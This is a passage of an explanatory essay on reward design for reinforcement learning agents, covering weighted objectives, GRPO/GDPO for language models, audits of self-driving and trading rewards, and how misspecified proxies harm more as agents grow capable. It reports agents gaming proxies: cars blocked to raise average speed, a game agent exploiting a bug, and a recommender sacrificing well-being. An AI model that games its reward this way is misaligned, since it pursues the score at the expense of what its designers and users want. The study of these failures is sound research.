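which gives about 3.99 for the careful policy, 4.69 for the middle and 3.00 for the aggressive.

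Multi-policy methods in multi-objective reinforcement learning produce several policies with different trade-offs, so a person can choose among them afterwards. In *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning*, Fernández Vicente (2025) applies this approach to a market maker, a firm that continually offers to buy and sell an asset. The firm earns the difference between its two prices but risks losing money on the stock it holds. The thesis compares sets of policies found this way with sets found by weighting the rewards. A trader looking at such a set can see how much profit they would give up for each reduction in inventory risk, and doesn't have to guess a λ beforehand.

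### Whether one number can express every goal

The limits of weighted sums are part of a broader dispute. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and its associated abilities can arise from maximising a single reward. A squirrel that minimises its hunger, for example, needs perception to identify good nuts, memory to find the ones it has buried, and social skill to stop others from stealing them. Silver and colleagues state that a scalar reward (a single number at each step) "can represent weighted combinations of objectives" as well as attitudes to risk.

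Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that a weighted combination can't select every optimal trade-off, which is the problem with the middle policy. Some preferences don't fit any single number, they add, such as a strict priority for one goal over another. (For a short list of policies this is not a problem. With λ = 0, any w above 2 ranks the shop's three policies by service alone. The difficulty arises when goals can vary continuously, because any finite weight then lets a large enough gain in profit outweigh a tiny loss of service.)

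Vamplew and colleagues also argue that although evolution may select for reproduction alone, an animal has separate drives such as hunger, thirst and pain, which matter on different timescales. An agent that learns about its goals separately can also adapt quickly when priorities change. If the shop's agent had learned all three policies, it could switch to the middle one on the day the owner complained about service, whereas an agent that had seen only the weighted total would have to learn again.

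*Reward is enough* is mainly about abilities. Silver and colleagues suggest that many different rewards would produce similar abilities, so an agent trained on profit alone could become very capable and still follow the aggressive policy. They distinguish their proposal from Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which matters more for misspecification. It holds that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a scalar reward.

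Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly what this requires. They start with a person's preferences over possible histories, including gambles between them, and prove that a step-by-step reward can express these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions. (The discount factor may vary from step to step.)

| Condition | What it requires |
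|---|---|
| Completeness | The person can compare any two options, or is indifferent between them |
| Transitivity | Someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of C doesn't reverse the preference between them |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same first step to two futures multiplies the difference in their value by a factor that depends only on that step |

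The shop owner violates continuity if she won't accept any chance of poor service. She prefers the middle policy to the careful one and the careful one to the aggressive one. But she considers any gamble that includes the aggressive policy, however small its chance, worse than the careful policy. So no gamble between the middle and aggressive policies is exactly as good to her as the careful one.

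A threshold of 5 on average service breaks continuity too, because any gamble between the middle and aggressive policies has mean service below 5 and so doesn't qualify. It also breaks independence, as Bowling and colleagues show with a similar example. The middle policy is preferred to the aggressive one, which doesn't qualify, but the preference reverses when each is combined with the careful policy in a 50-50 gamble. The gamble with the middle policy has mean service of 7 and mean profit of $5,000, while the gamble with the aggressive policy has mean service of 6, which qualifies, and mean profit of $7,000.

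Continuity is restored if the owner accepts even a small risk of the aggressive policy. Suppose she finds the careful policy exactly as good as a gamble with a 999 in 1,000 chance of the middle policy and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the aggressive one. The designer can then reward the agent with each week's profit, minus $2,004,000 for any week with service below 5. The gamble and the careful policy both have an expected reward of $4,000, and the middle policy ranks first with $6,000. No weight on the service score could produce this ranking, but the new term does because it matches what the owner cares about. However, the size of the penalty depends on her judgment of a tiny probability, which is difficult to make. If the true figure is 1 in 100, the penalty should be only $204,000.

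The dispute about risk depends largely on what information the reward may use. Skalse and Abate's proof about risk aversion covers only rewards that depend on the current situation and action, so it does not necessarily contradict Silver and colleagues. Bowling and colleagues note that the first four conditions are enough if the reward can depend on the whole history. Silver and colleagues' definition allows such a reward, though computing it can require a complete record of that history.

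Skalse and Abate identify another kind of problematic goal, which concerns what the agent is able to do rather than what it does. For example, an owner might want the agent always to be able to return to its old supplier, whether or not it ever does. For any one market, a designer can write an ordinary reward for this goal by working out which situations leave the option open. But Skalse and Abate prove that, apart from trivial cases, no single reward expresses such a goal in every environment, so the designer would have to repeat the work whenever the agent moved to a new market.

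### Several rewards for one language model

Developers of language models face the same problems when they train for accuracy, brevity, correct formatting and other goals at once. Many use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several responses to the same question and learns from how they compare. A response with total reward r gets an advantage of

(r − group mean) / group standard deviation,

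and training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. With several goals, *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) describes the standard approach as adding up the weighted rewards first and then computing the advantage.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *GDPO* that computing a single advantage from the summed rewards loses information. Suppose a model writes two responses and can earn 1 point for correctness and 1 for format. If one response earns 0 and the other earns 1, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second response instead earns 2 by meeting both goals, the advantages are the same. GDPO computes a separate advantage for each reward and then adds them, so the response that meets both goals gets 1.41. In five training runs on a task that involved calling software tools, this method raised a small model's average accuracy from 30.2% under GRPO to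 32.8%, and its rate of correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%.

Separate advantages also remove the problem of units, since dividing by the standard deviation cancels them. But for rewards measured in money, the exchange rate then depends on the group. With two responses and equal weights, a profit difference of either $1,000 or $10 counts the same as a one-point difference in service, so the agent would in effect pay up to $1,000 for a point in one group and $10 in another. The problem is milder for rewards that are always 0 or 1. In a group of 16 responses, a reward that only one response earns is scaled up about twice as much as a reward that eight of them earn.

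Liu and colleagues also tested whether changing a weight has the effect designers expect. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, an open language model, on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words). They kept the weight on correctness at 1. When they lowered the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong responses hardly changed, moving by at most 1.3 percentage points on problems from the AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. As in the shop, a designer could halve a weight and wrongly conclude that it didn't matter.

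Liu and colleagues' explanation is that writing a short answer is much easier than solving the problem, so the model learns brevity first whatever the weights. GRPO's formula can also cancel the length weight entirely. If every response in a group is wrong, their rewards differ only because of length, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the weight. This can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues' own method applies the weights after that division and responded almost as little to them.

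They had more success when they gave the length reward only to correct answers.

| Training | Accuracy on AIME | Responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, separate length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, separate length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

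With separate rewards and equal weights, both methods reduced the model's accuracy on these problems. The conditional reward recovered much or all of the loss but led to more overlong responses. With it, the length weight also had a steadier effect. The AIME set has only 30 questions, so differences of two or three points are weak evidence, but the differences in length are much larger.

Adding a third goal can also worsen results on the others. In a programming task, Liu and colleagues added a reward for code that runs without errors. On one set of problems, the share of programs with errors fell from 36.2% to 28.0%, but the share of tests passed also fell, from 48.4% to 45.1%. On another set, the share of programs with errors fell from 13.2% to 2.5% with almost no drop in the share of tests passed.

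Some developers limit a secondary reward so that it can't overturn a large difference in the main one. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains search agents on the quality of their answers, from 0 to 1, plus 0.25 times a score for finding useful material, also from 0 to 1. A fully correct answer always beats a completely wrong one, but the search score can still outweigh smaller differences in quality. For example, an answer of quality 0.5 with a perfect search scores 0.75, while one of quality 0.6 with no search credit scores 0.6. Before the main training, the developers applied several weights to thousands of saved attempts and counted how often each weight reversed the ranking.

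Other methods change the weights during training, because the model learns some goals sooner than others. Which goal it learns first depends on the task. In *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026), the format reward can level off early and dilute the influence of accuracy. In the tool-calling task in *SAW* (2026), correctness levels off quickly while format is still changing. *SAW* adjusts the weights by stage of training, and *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* shifts them towards goals the model has not yet mastered. These methods may teach all the goals more efficiently, but the exchange rate changes during training, so the designer can't infer the final trade-off from the initial weights.

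Rewards can also rise and fall together, as variance and poor service do in the shop. If two rewards largely measure the same quality, adding them gives that quality roughly double the weight, even though each weight looks reasonable by itself. *CorrGRPO* (2026) accounts for such correlations when it scales the training signal.

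## How weights are chosen in driving and trading systems

Designers of driving and trading agents mostly choose their weights by trial and error. They write a weighted sum, train an agent on it, watch what the agent does, and adjust the weights until they like the result. The best evidence about the resulting weights comes from self-driving cars, where Knox and colleagues worked out how a car would behave under published reward functions.

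### An audit of driving rewards

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers, published between 2017 and 2020, on cars that learn to drive by reinforcement learning. They included every such paper they could find at the leading robotics and machine learning venues, plus some from specialist driving venues. They studied ten closely and wrote to the authors for missing details. Only one of the ten had fully described its reward function, discount factor, step length and rules for ending a run.

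Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly used shaping rewards, and two more arguably did. The designers rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight or overtaking, and one paper penalised having the turn signal on. These are guesses about how to drive well, and they are wrong in some situations. Knox and colleagues studied eight of the thirteen papers closely, and none of those eight separated the shaping rewards from the true reward or guaranteed that they were harmless. One team, which trained a car for a racing game, did notice that its car took a poor line through the course, partly because the reward favoured the middle of the track.

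All eight teams that explained how they chose their rewards had written a weighted sum and then adjusted the weights or terms by hand until the algorithm learned a policy that satisfied them. A reward chosen this way may suit only the algorithm and conditions that the designer tested. Knox and colleagues also suspect that designers train for longer once they have settled on a reward. If so, the final agent may behave differently from the ones they watched while making adjustments.

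### Comparing a crash with a parked car

A simple test of a driving reward function is to compare the total reward it gives in two imaginary scenarios. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. Knox and colleagues could calculate both totals for nine of the ten papers, and seven of those nine reward functions scored the crash higher.

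| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Complete the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving in the CARLA simulator (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Driving through a roundabout (2019) | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Crossing an intersection (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd (2019) | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

In the CARLA reward, each metre of progress earns 1 point. Collision damage runs from 0 to 1 and has a weight of 0.00002, so wrecking the car subtracts only as much as 0.02 millimetres of progress adds. In the roundabout task, a collision deducts 10 points, which the car can earn in about a fifth of a second at its best speed. Both rewards include a collision term but give it too little weight.

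The other two reward functions pass this test, but they still have to balance the chance of a crash against the benefit of arriving. Let p be the probability of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(idle) = pG(success) + (1 − p)G(crash).

Suppose a designer gives 10 points for success, −100 for a crash and 0 for staying parked. If p is the probability of success, driving and staying parked have the same expected score when 0 = 10p − 100(1 − p), which gives p = 10/11. Even though the penalty is ten times the reward, the agent gains by driving as long as it crashes on fewer than 1 trip in 11.

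For the intersection task, p is 0.835, so driving is worthwhile with a crash on up to about 1 crossing in 6. For the crowd task, p is 0.962, which allows a crash on 1 trip in 26, or about one per kilometre, since each trip is 40 metres long. Driving is worthwhile at these crash rates partly because a parked car loses 0.1 points at each of 1,200 steps, a total of 120 points. The appendix prints the crash return for the crowd task as −516, but the formula and the published value of p both give −2,342.

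Knox and colleagues compared these limits with rough estimates for American drivers. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions, the one for the crowd task, makes driving worthwhile at a crash rate 2,000 times that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. If we exclude the one for the racing game, where real safety standards don't apply, six of the remaining eight still score the crash above the parked car. The calculations assume, among other things, a trip length of 1 kilometre for several papers, but a gap this large would remain even after fairly large changes to the assumptions.

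The test measures the trade-off in the reward, not how often the trained cars crashed. An agent that could avoid a collision with little loss of reward would usually score higher by doing so. The danger arises when avoiding a collision means giving up progress or time, because the reward penalizes the collision far too little in comparison.

The same arithmetic gives the crash penalty a designer would need. In the comparison above, the drunk teenager crashes about once every 2,000 kilometres, or once in 200 trips of 10 kilometres. If a successful trip is worth 10 points, the penalty has to be about 2,000 points to make that the highest crash rate the reward would accept. Knox and colleagues assume that drinking multiplies the risk by 37, so lowering the limit to a sober teenager's crash rate would take a penalty of about 74,000 points.

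### Whether large penalties stop an agent from learning

Designers have a practical reason to keep the crash penalty small. An agent early in training that crashes on half its trips averages a reward of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45 per trip if it drives and 0 if it stays parked. It may correctly learn not to move, and then it never gets the practice it needs to improve. With a crash penalty of 5, driving averages 2.5, so the agent keeps practising.

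Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or treat the leniency as temporary shaping, with a crash penalty that starts small and rises to its true value as the agent improves. Once the agent crashes on only 1 trip in 20, driving earns an average of 4.5 even with the full penalty of 100, so the agent has no reason to stop. They also object to lenient penalties in principle. How much people mind a collision doesn't depend on how well the car currently drives, so the true reward should not depend on the car's skill either.

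This answers the objection in theory, but Knox and colleagues leave it to later work to show that cars can learn this way. Learning this way would be difficult with a realistic penalty. With a penalty of 74,000 points, driving is worthwhile only if the car crashes on fewer than 1 trip in 7,400, and an agent needs a very large number of trips to learn whether it crashes that rarely.

### Eight checks for a reward function

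The parked-car comparison and the indifference test are two of eight checks that Knox and colleagues propose. A reward function that fails any of the first four is flawed, and failing any of the last four is a warning that it may be.

| Check | What the designer asks |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward include hints about how to act, with no good argument that they are safe? |
| Order of preference | Does it rank two outcomes the opposite way from nearly everyone? |
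| Risk tolerance | What chance of failure does it make worth taking? |
| Loopholes | When the agent misbehaves, would the same run without the misbehaviour score lower? |
| Missing terms | Does it leave out an outcome that people care about? |
| Redundant terms | Do two terms count the same outcome? |
| Trial and error | Did someone tune the reward to make an agent perform better? |
| Incomplete description | Has the designer left part of the task undefined, such as when a run ends? |

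A self-driving car's reward counts damage to the car twice if it penalises both collisions and repair bills. The designer can't simply remove one of the terms, because only the collision penalty covers injured people and only the repair bill covers ordinary wear. The designer has to split the collision penalty into parts and remove the part for damage to the car, which the repair bill already covers.

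Most of these checks need only the formula and some arithmetic, so a designer can apply them before training. Trial and error is sometimes legitimate. A designer can freely tune hints that are separate from the true reward, and may change the true reward if an agent's behaviour reveals something about what people want. But it is a mistake to change the true reward because the algorithm has trouble maximising it.

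### Experts in a game with a known goal

Nobody has written down the true objective of driving, so an audit of driving papers can't show how often designers fail to express what they want. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by giving experts a small game with a known goal. They also surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward function in the previous year. Of these, 22 had refined it by trial and error, and 15 had started from somebody else's. Thirteen had changed the reward because the agent's performance had levelled off too low, and seven because the agent had found a loophole.

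The game takes place on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent lives for 200 steps, and the goal is to spend as many of them as possible not hungry. The agent can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty, and eating satisfies hunger for one step. Drinking at the water removes thirst, which returns with a 10% chance at each step. The designer chooses four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

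| Agent's state | A correct reward | One expert's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

The best policy under the expert's reward values is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the values look sensible as a ranking of how good each state is. Suppose the food is nine steps away and the agent eats ten times before it gets thirsty. It earns about 9 × 0.3 on the way there, 10 × 1 while eating and 9 × (−1) on the way back. That totals 3.7 over 28 steps, compared with about 8.4 for staying at the water.

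Booth and colleagues found that 83% of their 30 participants chose reward values by judging how good each state was. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time or that it matters how often the agent visits each state. One of this smaller group said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", yet submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state.

Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) submitted rewards that failed to encode the task. Most of these failures depended on the layout. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 participants' rewards were correct, compared with 14 when the food and water were as far apart as possible. A designer who tested only the adjacent layout could easily have missed the error. Almost all the participants (97%) added shaping, although the algorithms could learn the game without it.

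The participants had experience with reinforcement learning, but seven were undergraduates, most of the others were graduate students, and they had only an hour. A professional team would have more time, but it would face a much harder task and have no correct answer to compare with.

### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of participants overfitted their rewards, choosing numbers that worked poorly with other algorithms or settings. This figure represents 15 of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in the easier layouts. Those 15 had earlier tried a reward that clearly beat their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. With one of the algorithms, one participant's discarded reward scored 138,092 and the final choice scored 1,031.

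This definition of overfitting is loose. With about four rewards per person and three algorithms, an earlier attempt had many chances to win, and some of those wins may have been luck. Booth and colleagues' computer experiments are more convincing. They tested 5,196 reward functions with the same algorithm under different discount factors. The ranking with a factor of 0.99 was almost unrelated to the ranking with 0.8 (a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings). In 1,000 further runs, one reward function averaged about 12,600 with a factor of 0.99 and 94,300 with 0.8.

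A weight that worked in a published system may therefore fail when another team copies it, even if the task is the same. These experiments cover one small game, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown. But most of the surveyed practitioners had borrowed a reward function at some point, so the problem is probably common.

### From one financial measure to four

In trading, the designer can at least measure most outcomes in money or percentages. Srivastava and colleagues credit Moody and Saffell (1999) with pioneering agents that train directly on financial measures such as profit and the Sharpe ratio. The Sharpe ratio is calculated over a whole trading record, but a learning agent needs a reward at each step. Moody and Saffell's differential Sharpe ratio provides that reward by measuring how much each new return changes the ratio.

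Let A be a running average of past returns and B a running average of their squares. With a safe rate of zero, the Sharpe ratio is A/√(B − A²). A new return R pulls A slightly towards R and B slightly towards R², and the effect on the ratio is proportional to

[B(R − A) − ½A(R² − B)] / (B − A²)^(3/2).

Suppose returns have averaged 1% with a standard deviation of 2%, so that A = 1 and B = 5. A gain of 5% then scores 1.25, but a gain of 10% scores −0.31. The agent loses reward for the larger gain because the ratio counts unusually high returns as risk.

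The four-term reward that Srivastava and colleagues prefer to any single measure has this formula:

reward = w₁ × annual return − w₂ × downside deviation + w₃ × differential return + w₄ × Treynor ratio.

The differential return is the portfolio's average return minus a benchmark's, divided by β. The Treynor ratio is the annual return minus the safe rate, also divided by β. β is the portfolio's market exposure, meaning how strongly its returns move with the market's. A portfolio with β = 1 tends to rise and fall by the same percentage as the market.

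Three of the four terms reward a higher return, so w₁ alone does not show how much the agent cares about return. With 252 trading days in a year, an extra percentage point of annual return adds roughly

w₁ + w₄/β + w₃/(252β)

points to the score. If all four weights are 0.25, that is 0.50 at β = 1 and 1.09 at β = 0.3. The factor of 252 appears because the differential return uses average daily returns, which makes it tiny next to the annual figures.

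The downside deviation also uses daily returns. At β = 1, an agent with equal weights would accept an extra percentage point of daily downside deviation (about 16 points over a year) in exchange for half a point of annual return. Srivastava and colleagues suggest rescaling the terms but don't say whether they did so.

Dividing by β causes a more serious problem, because a low β inflates both ratios. The invented portfolios below assume a safe rate of 3%, a benchmark return of 10%, a daily downside deviation of 1% and four equal weights.

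| Portfolio | Annual return | β | Differential return | Treynor ratio | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 1 | 0.04 | 17 | 9.0 |
| B | 8% | 0.1 | −0.08 | 50 | 14.2 |
| C | −5% | −0.1 | 0.60 | 80 | 18.6 |

Portfolio B earns less than half as much as A and has the same downside deviation, but gets a higher reward. Portfolio C loses money but gets the highest reward, because dividing a loss by a negative exposure gives a positive number. An investment with low exposure to the market can also still be risky. For example, the shares of a small drug company can collapse after a failed trial on a day when the market barely moves.

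Srivastava and colleagues assume that β stays positive, typically between 0.3 and 3. At β = 0.3, portfolio B would score 5.9, which is lower than A's score. But the formula doesn't keep β within that range, and their agent can move it outside by betting on falling prices or holding no shares. Their results do not show the agent exploiting this, but a designer using the formula would be wise to add a limit.

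### Choosing trading weights from past data

Srivastava and colleagues chose the weights by grid search. They trained agents with different sets of weights, each adding up to 1, and compared the agents' risk and return on historical data. Steps of 0.1 would give 286 possible sets. The more sets a designer tries on the same history, the more likely it is that the best-performing set did well by chance.

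A grid search also can't determine an investor's preferences. It can find which weights would have performed best in the past, but only after someone has decided what counts as best. An investor who would sell everything after a 15% loss needs different weights from one who would wait, even if they trade the same shares over the same years.

The published results look good. On Nvidia shares, the agent reached a peak profit of 42% with a maximum fall of 8%, while competing strategies reached at most 38% and fell by up to 15%. On Costco shares, the agent's peak profit was 22%, compared with 20% for the best competing strategy. On Broadcom shares, the agent earned 36.4% a year with a Sharpe ratio of 1.04. Srivastava and colleagues compare that return with 10% to 12% for the broad US market.

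These results are weak evidence for the four-term reward. A peak profit is not what an investor ends up with, and a fairer comparison for the Broadcom result would be holding Broadcom shares. Srivastava and colleagues did not train the same agent on a simpler reward, so the results could come from the choice of shares, the algorithm or the period. They also do not report their weights, and their two versions of the formula swap w₃ and w₄, so anyone who copied weights from one version to the other would get a different objective.

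### Inventory penalties in market making

A market-making agent's reward needs a risk term for inventory, which builds up because buyers and sellers rarely arrive in equal numbers. An agent trained on profit alone may learn to bet on price movements, which can make or lose far more money than market making.

A recent example of a penalty comes from Chionas, Kleitsikas and colleagues (2026), in *SAiFE-gym*, a set of simulated cryptocurrency markets. The agent supplies a pool with cash and a risky asset, and earns fees when others trade against it. Its reward over a period of length T is

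V_T − V₀ − η(y_T − ŷ)² − φ∫(y_t − ŷ)²dt,

where V is the value of the agent's holdings, y is the amount of the risky asset it holds and ŷ is a target amount. The weight φ applies throughout the period, and η applies only at the end. In their experiments, Chionas and colleagues set φ to 0.4 and both η and ŷ to zero, without explaining the choice of φ.

The penalty grows with the square of the inventory, so doubling the inventory quadruples the penalty. An agent holding 5 units of the asset for one unit of time loses 10 points, and an agent holding 10 units loses 40. The target of zero inventory conflicts with earning fees, because the agent has to hold some of the risky asset to earn fees on trades at the current price. If the penalty weight φ is too high, the agent's best policy is to hold only cash and do no business.

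The penalty is closely related to the variance penalty. If the price is S and its volatility is σ, holding y units for one unit of time exposes the agent to a variance of about σ²S²y². Charging φy² is then the same as charging λ times the variance, with

λ = φ/(σ²S²).

At a price of 100 and a volatility of 0.03, φ = 0.4 corresponds to λ = 0.044. Chionas and colleagues also trained an agent with the same φ in markets with volatilities from 0.01 to 0.05. Over that range, λ falls from 0.4 to 0.016, so the agent is 25 times more averse to variance in the calmest market than in the most volatile one. An investor with a constant aversion to variance would want φ to rise with volatility.

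Fernández Vicente objects to fixed penalties for a different reason, that they ignore how much cash the market maker has. The same inventory is more dangerous to a firm that is short of cash. Fernández Vicente's reward therefore uses an inventory threshold that changes with the agent's cash during the trading session, and one of its coefficients controls how strongly inventory affects the reward.

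Evidence on how much inventory penalties help is limited. Chionas and colleagues did not train an agent without the penalty, so their experiments can't isolate its effect. They cite Spooner and colleagues (2018), who found that agents with inventory-aware rewards could outperform simple benchmark strategies in a simulated market.

The experiments that Fernández Vicente's thesis reports before turning to inventory risk at least show how widely results can vary. An agent that had learned in a market without other learning agents was moved to a more competitive one. It averaged about $780,000 per simulation, but its worst loss was about $8.2 million. An agent still learning in the new market averaged $121,000, with a worst loss of $76,000. A designer who compared only the averages would have picked the first agent. The simulations had no transaction fees, and inventory may not explain the whole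 difference between the agents.

### Putting a price on every outcome

Knox and colleagues suggest avoiding arbitrary weights by expressing every outcome in money. The reward for a drive would be the expected change in net profit for everyone it affects, including passengers, pedestrians and the company. Unlike the company's own profit, this reward would include the full cost of a pedestrian's broken leg even if the company never had to pay for it.

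Some outcomes that seem impossible to price already have prices. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation set the value of a statistical life at $11.6 million, which is a way of valuing small changes in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $116 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $11.6 million to prevent one expected death.

Suppose a trip is worth $20 to the passenger and a serious crash would kill one person. By the indifference test, the trip is worth making only if the chance of such a crash is below 1 in 580,000, which is far stricter than the 1 in 11 from the earlier example. At the same price per death, a shortcut that saves a minute, worth 30 cents, is justified only if it adds less than about a 1 in 39 million chance of a death.

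A price is still a weight, because it acts as an exchange rate, but people can check it against evidence and argue about it in familiar terms. For example, many people would notice if a designer valued a life at $50, but a collision weight of 0.00002 means little to most people.

Some outcomes are hard to weight because they are hard to define. Knox and colleagues consider a reward that is the same for every metre of progress. A car that always stops exactly halfway then scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Most passengers would much prefer the second. The value of being dropped off halfway also depends on the passenger's plans, since someone fetching urgent medicine loses more than someone buying a snack. Breaking the law leads to fines, lost time and possibly prison, as well as harm to other people that another term may already include.

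Official safety measures don't solve this problem. California requires companies to report how far their cars travel per disengagement, which is when the automated system switches off or a safety driver takes over. A driver who takes over more readily worsens that figure but may prevent collisions. Like distance per collision, the measure covers only progress and one kind of failure, and leaves out most of what people care about in a drive.

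Knox and colleagues suggest measuring reward in money as a direction for research, but have not tested such a reward. The proposal also raises an ethical problem, because what people will pay depends on their wealth. A car that added up willingness to pay would give more weight to a rich passenger's lost minute than to a poor pedestrian's.

The price people put on a harm can also depend on how the designer asks for it. Suppose night deliveries save the shop $100 a week but wake the neighbours. Together, the neighbours might be able to pay only $50 a week for quiet but want at least $300 a week to accept the noise. An agent that counts the noise as a $50 cost will schedule the deliveries, while one that counts it as a $300 cost will not. To choose between the two prices, the designer has to decide whether the neighbours have a right to quiet or must pay for it.

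## Why a wrong objective does more harm in a more capable agent

The harm a flawed objective does depends on the agent's ability as well as the formula. Suppose the shop's designer scores the agent on profit alone. An unskilled agent can run only the careful policy. A more capable agent can also run the middle policy, so it switches to that one, which raises profit from $4,000 to $6,000 a week and is the policy the owner wants. An even more capable agent switches to the aggressive policy, which raises profit to $10,000 but lowers service from 5 to 3. The owner ranks this policy last. The formula is equally wrong in all three cases, but it does harm only once the agent is capable of running the aggressive policy.

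### Nine flawed rewards and agents of different ability

Pan and colleagues looked for this pattern in four simulations. The agent controls some of the cars on a road network, sets social-distancing rules during a COVID-19 outbreak, gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, or plays the Atari game *Riverraid*, in which the player flies a plane over a river and shoots enemies. They trained agents on nine flawed proxies and measured how well each agent did by the true reward.

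The experiments varied capability mainly by changing the size of the agents' neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the simulation. Some agents also trained for longer, controlled a car's acceleration more finely, or received better information about infections.

| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | Kind of error | Did the true reward fall? | Was there a sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
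| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Gives health too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID-19 | Leaves out political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
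| *Riverraid* | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
| *Riverraid* | Adds a penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Insulin | Uses health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies lowered the true reward, four of them through a sudden change in behaviour. The clearest case is the motorway merge with average speed as the proxy. Smaller networks let the cars on the slip road merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Networks above a certain size stopped those cars completely, which raised the average speed but made the average commute much longer. A designer who had tested only the smaller networks would have seen no trend that predicted this change.

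The insulin case has no such jump. Every five minutes, the agent reads the patient's glucose level and chooses a dose. The proxy measures the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, while the true reward is the expected cost of treatment to a patient who is short of money. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. The larger networks' treatment cost more overall, so they used more than that many extra units for each visit they prevented. A patient with generous insurance might still prefer that treatment, and for her the proxy would be closer to the true objective.

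Whether the COVID-19 result counts as harm also depends on the true objective. The larger network tightened restrictions earlier than the smaller one, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This policy scores very well on the proxy, which covers health and the economy, but badly on the true reward, because people may resent strict rules when few can see anyone getting ill.

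In *Riverraid*, greater ability helped. The proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks shot less but flew better, so they survived longer and earned points by passing checkpoints. (Some agents did find a bug that kept the plane still at the start of the level, which earned a high proxy reward.)

Only one of the four misweighted proxies lowered the true reward, compared with three of the four ontological errors, which use the wrong measure. It would be risky to conclude that wrong weights are mostly safe, because Pan and colleagues tested the proxies mainly by varying network size. When they instead trained a *Riverraid* agent for longer on a proxy that underpenalised jerky movement, the true reward rose at first and then fell. In a separate collection of policies for the merging task, one of the researchers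 also labelled 7 of 10 policies trained on a misweighted reward "problematic" compared with other policies, which is hard to reconcile with the main results. The team built all nine proxies by hand, so the fraction that lowered the true reward, five in nine, is not an estimate of how often real designers' mistakes do harm.

In most of the cases Pan and colleagues checked, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, yet reward hacking still occurred. The correlation was lower for fully trained agents than for agents early in training, so a designer who checks it early would overestimate how closely the proxy tracks the true reward once training is complete.

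### What happens to the things a score leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) shows mathematically how leaving something out of an objective can become disastrous when the agent is capable. In its model, a state s of the world has L attributes, and its value to a person, U(s), rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a lowest possible level. The agent's proxy covers only some of the attributes, and the agent keeps changing the world until its proxy score is as close as possible to the maximum.

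One of the paper's examples is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being. True value is the sum of these four quantities, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy objective includes only advertising revenue and the quality of engagement.

| State | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
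|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest proxy score | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

With this invented starting point, the agent can pass through the best possible state on its way to the highest proxy score. The final state is worse than the start. An agent that wastes resources can improve everything at once by wasting less, but once it uses them fully, any further gain in revenue or engagement has to reduce diversity or well-being. A more capable agent reaches that point sooner.

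The loss in this example is limited because the omitted attributes stop at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the true value can end up below any level u, however low, under two conditions:

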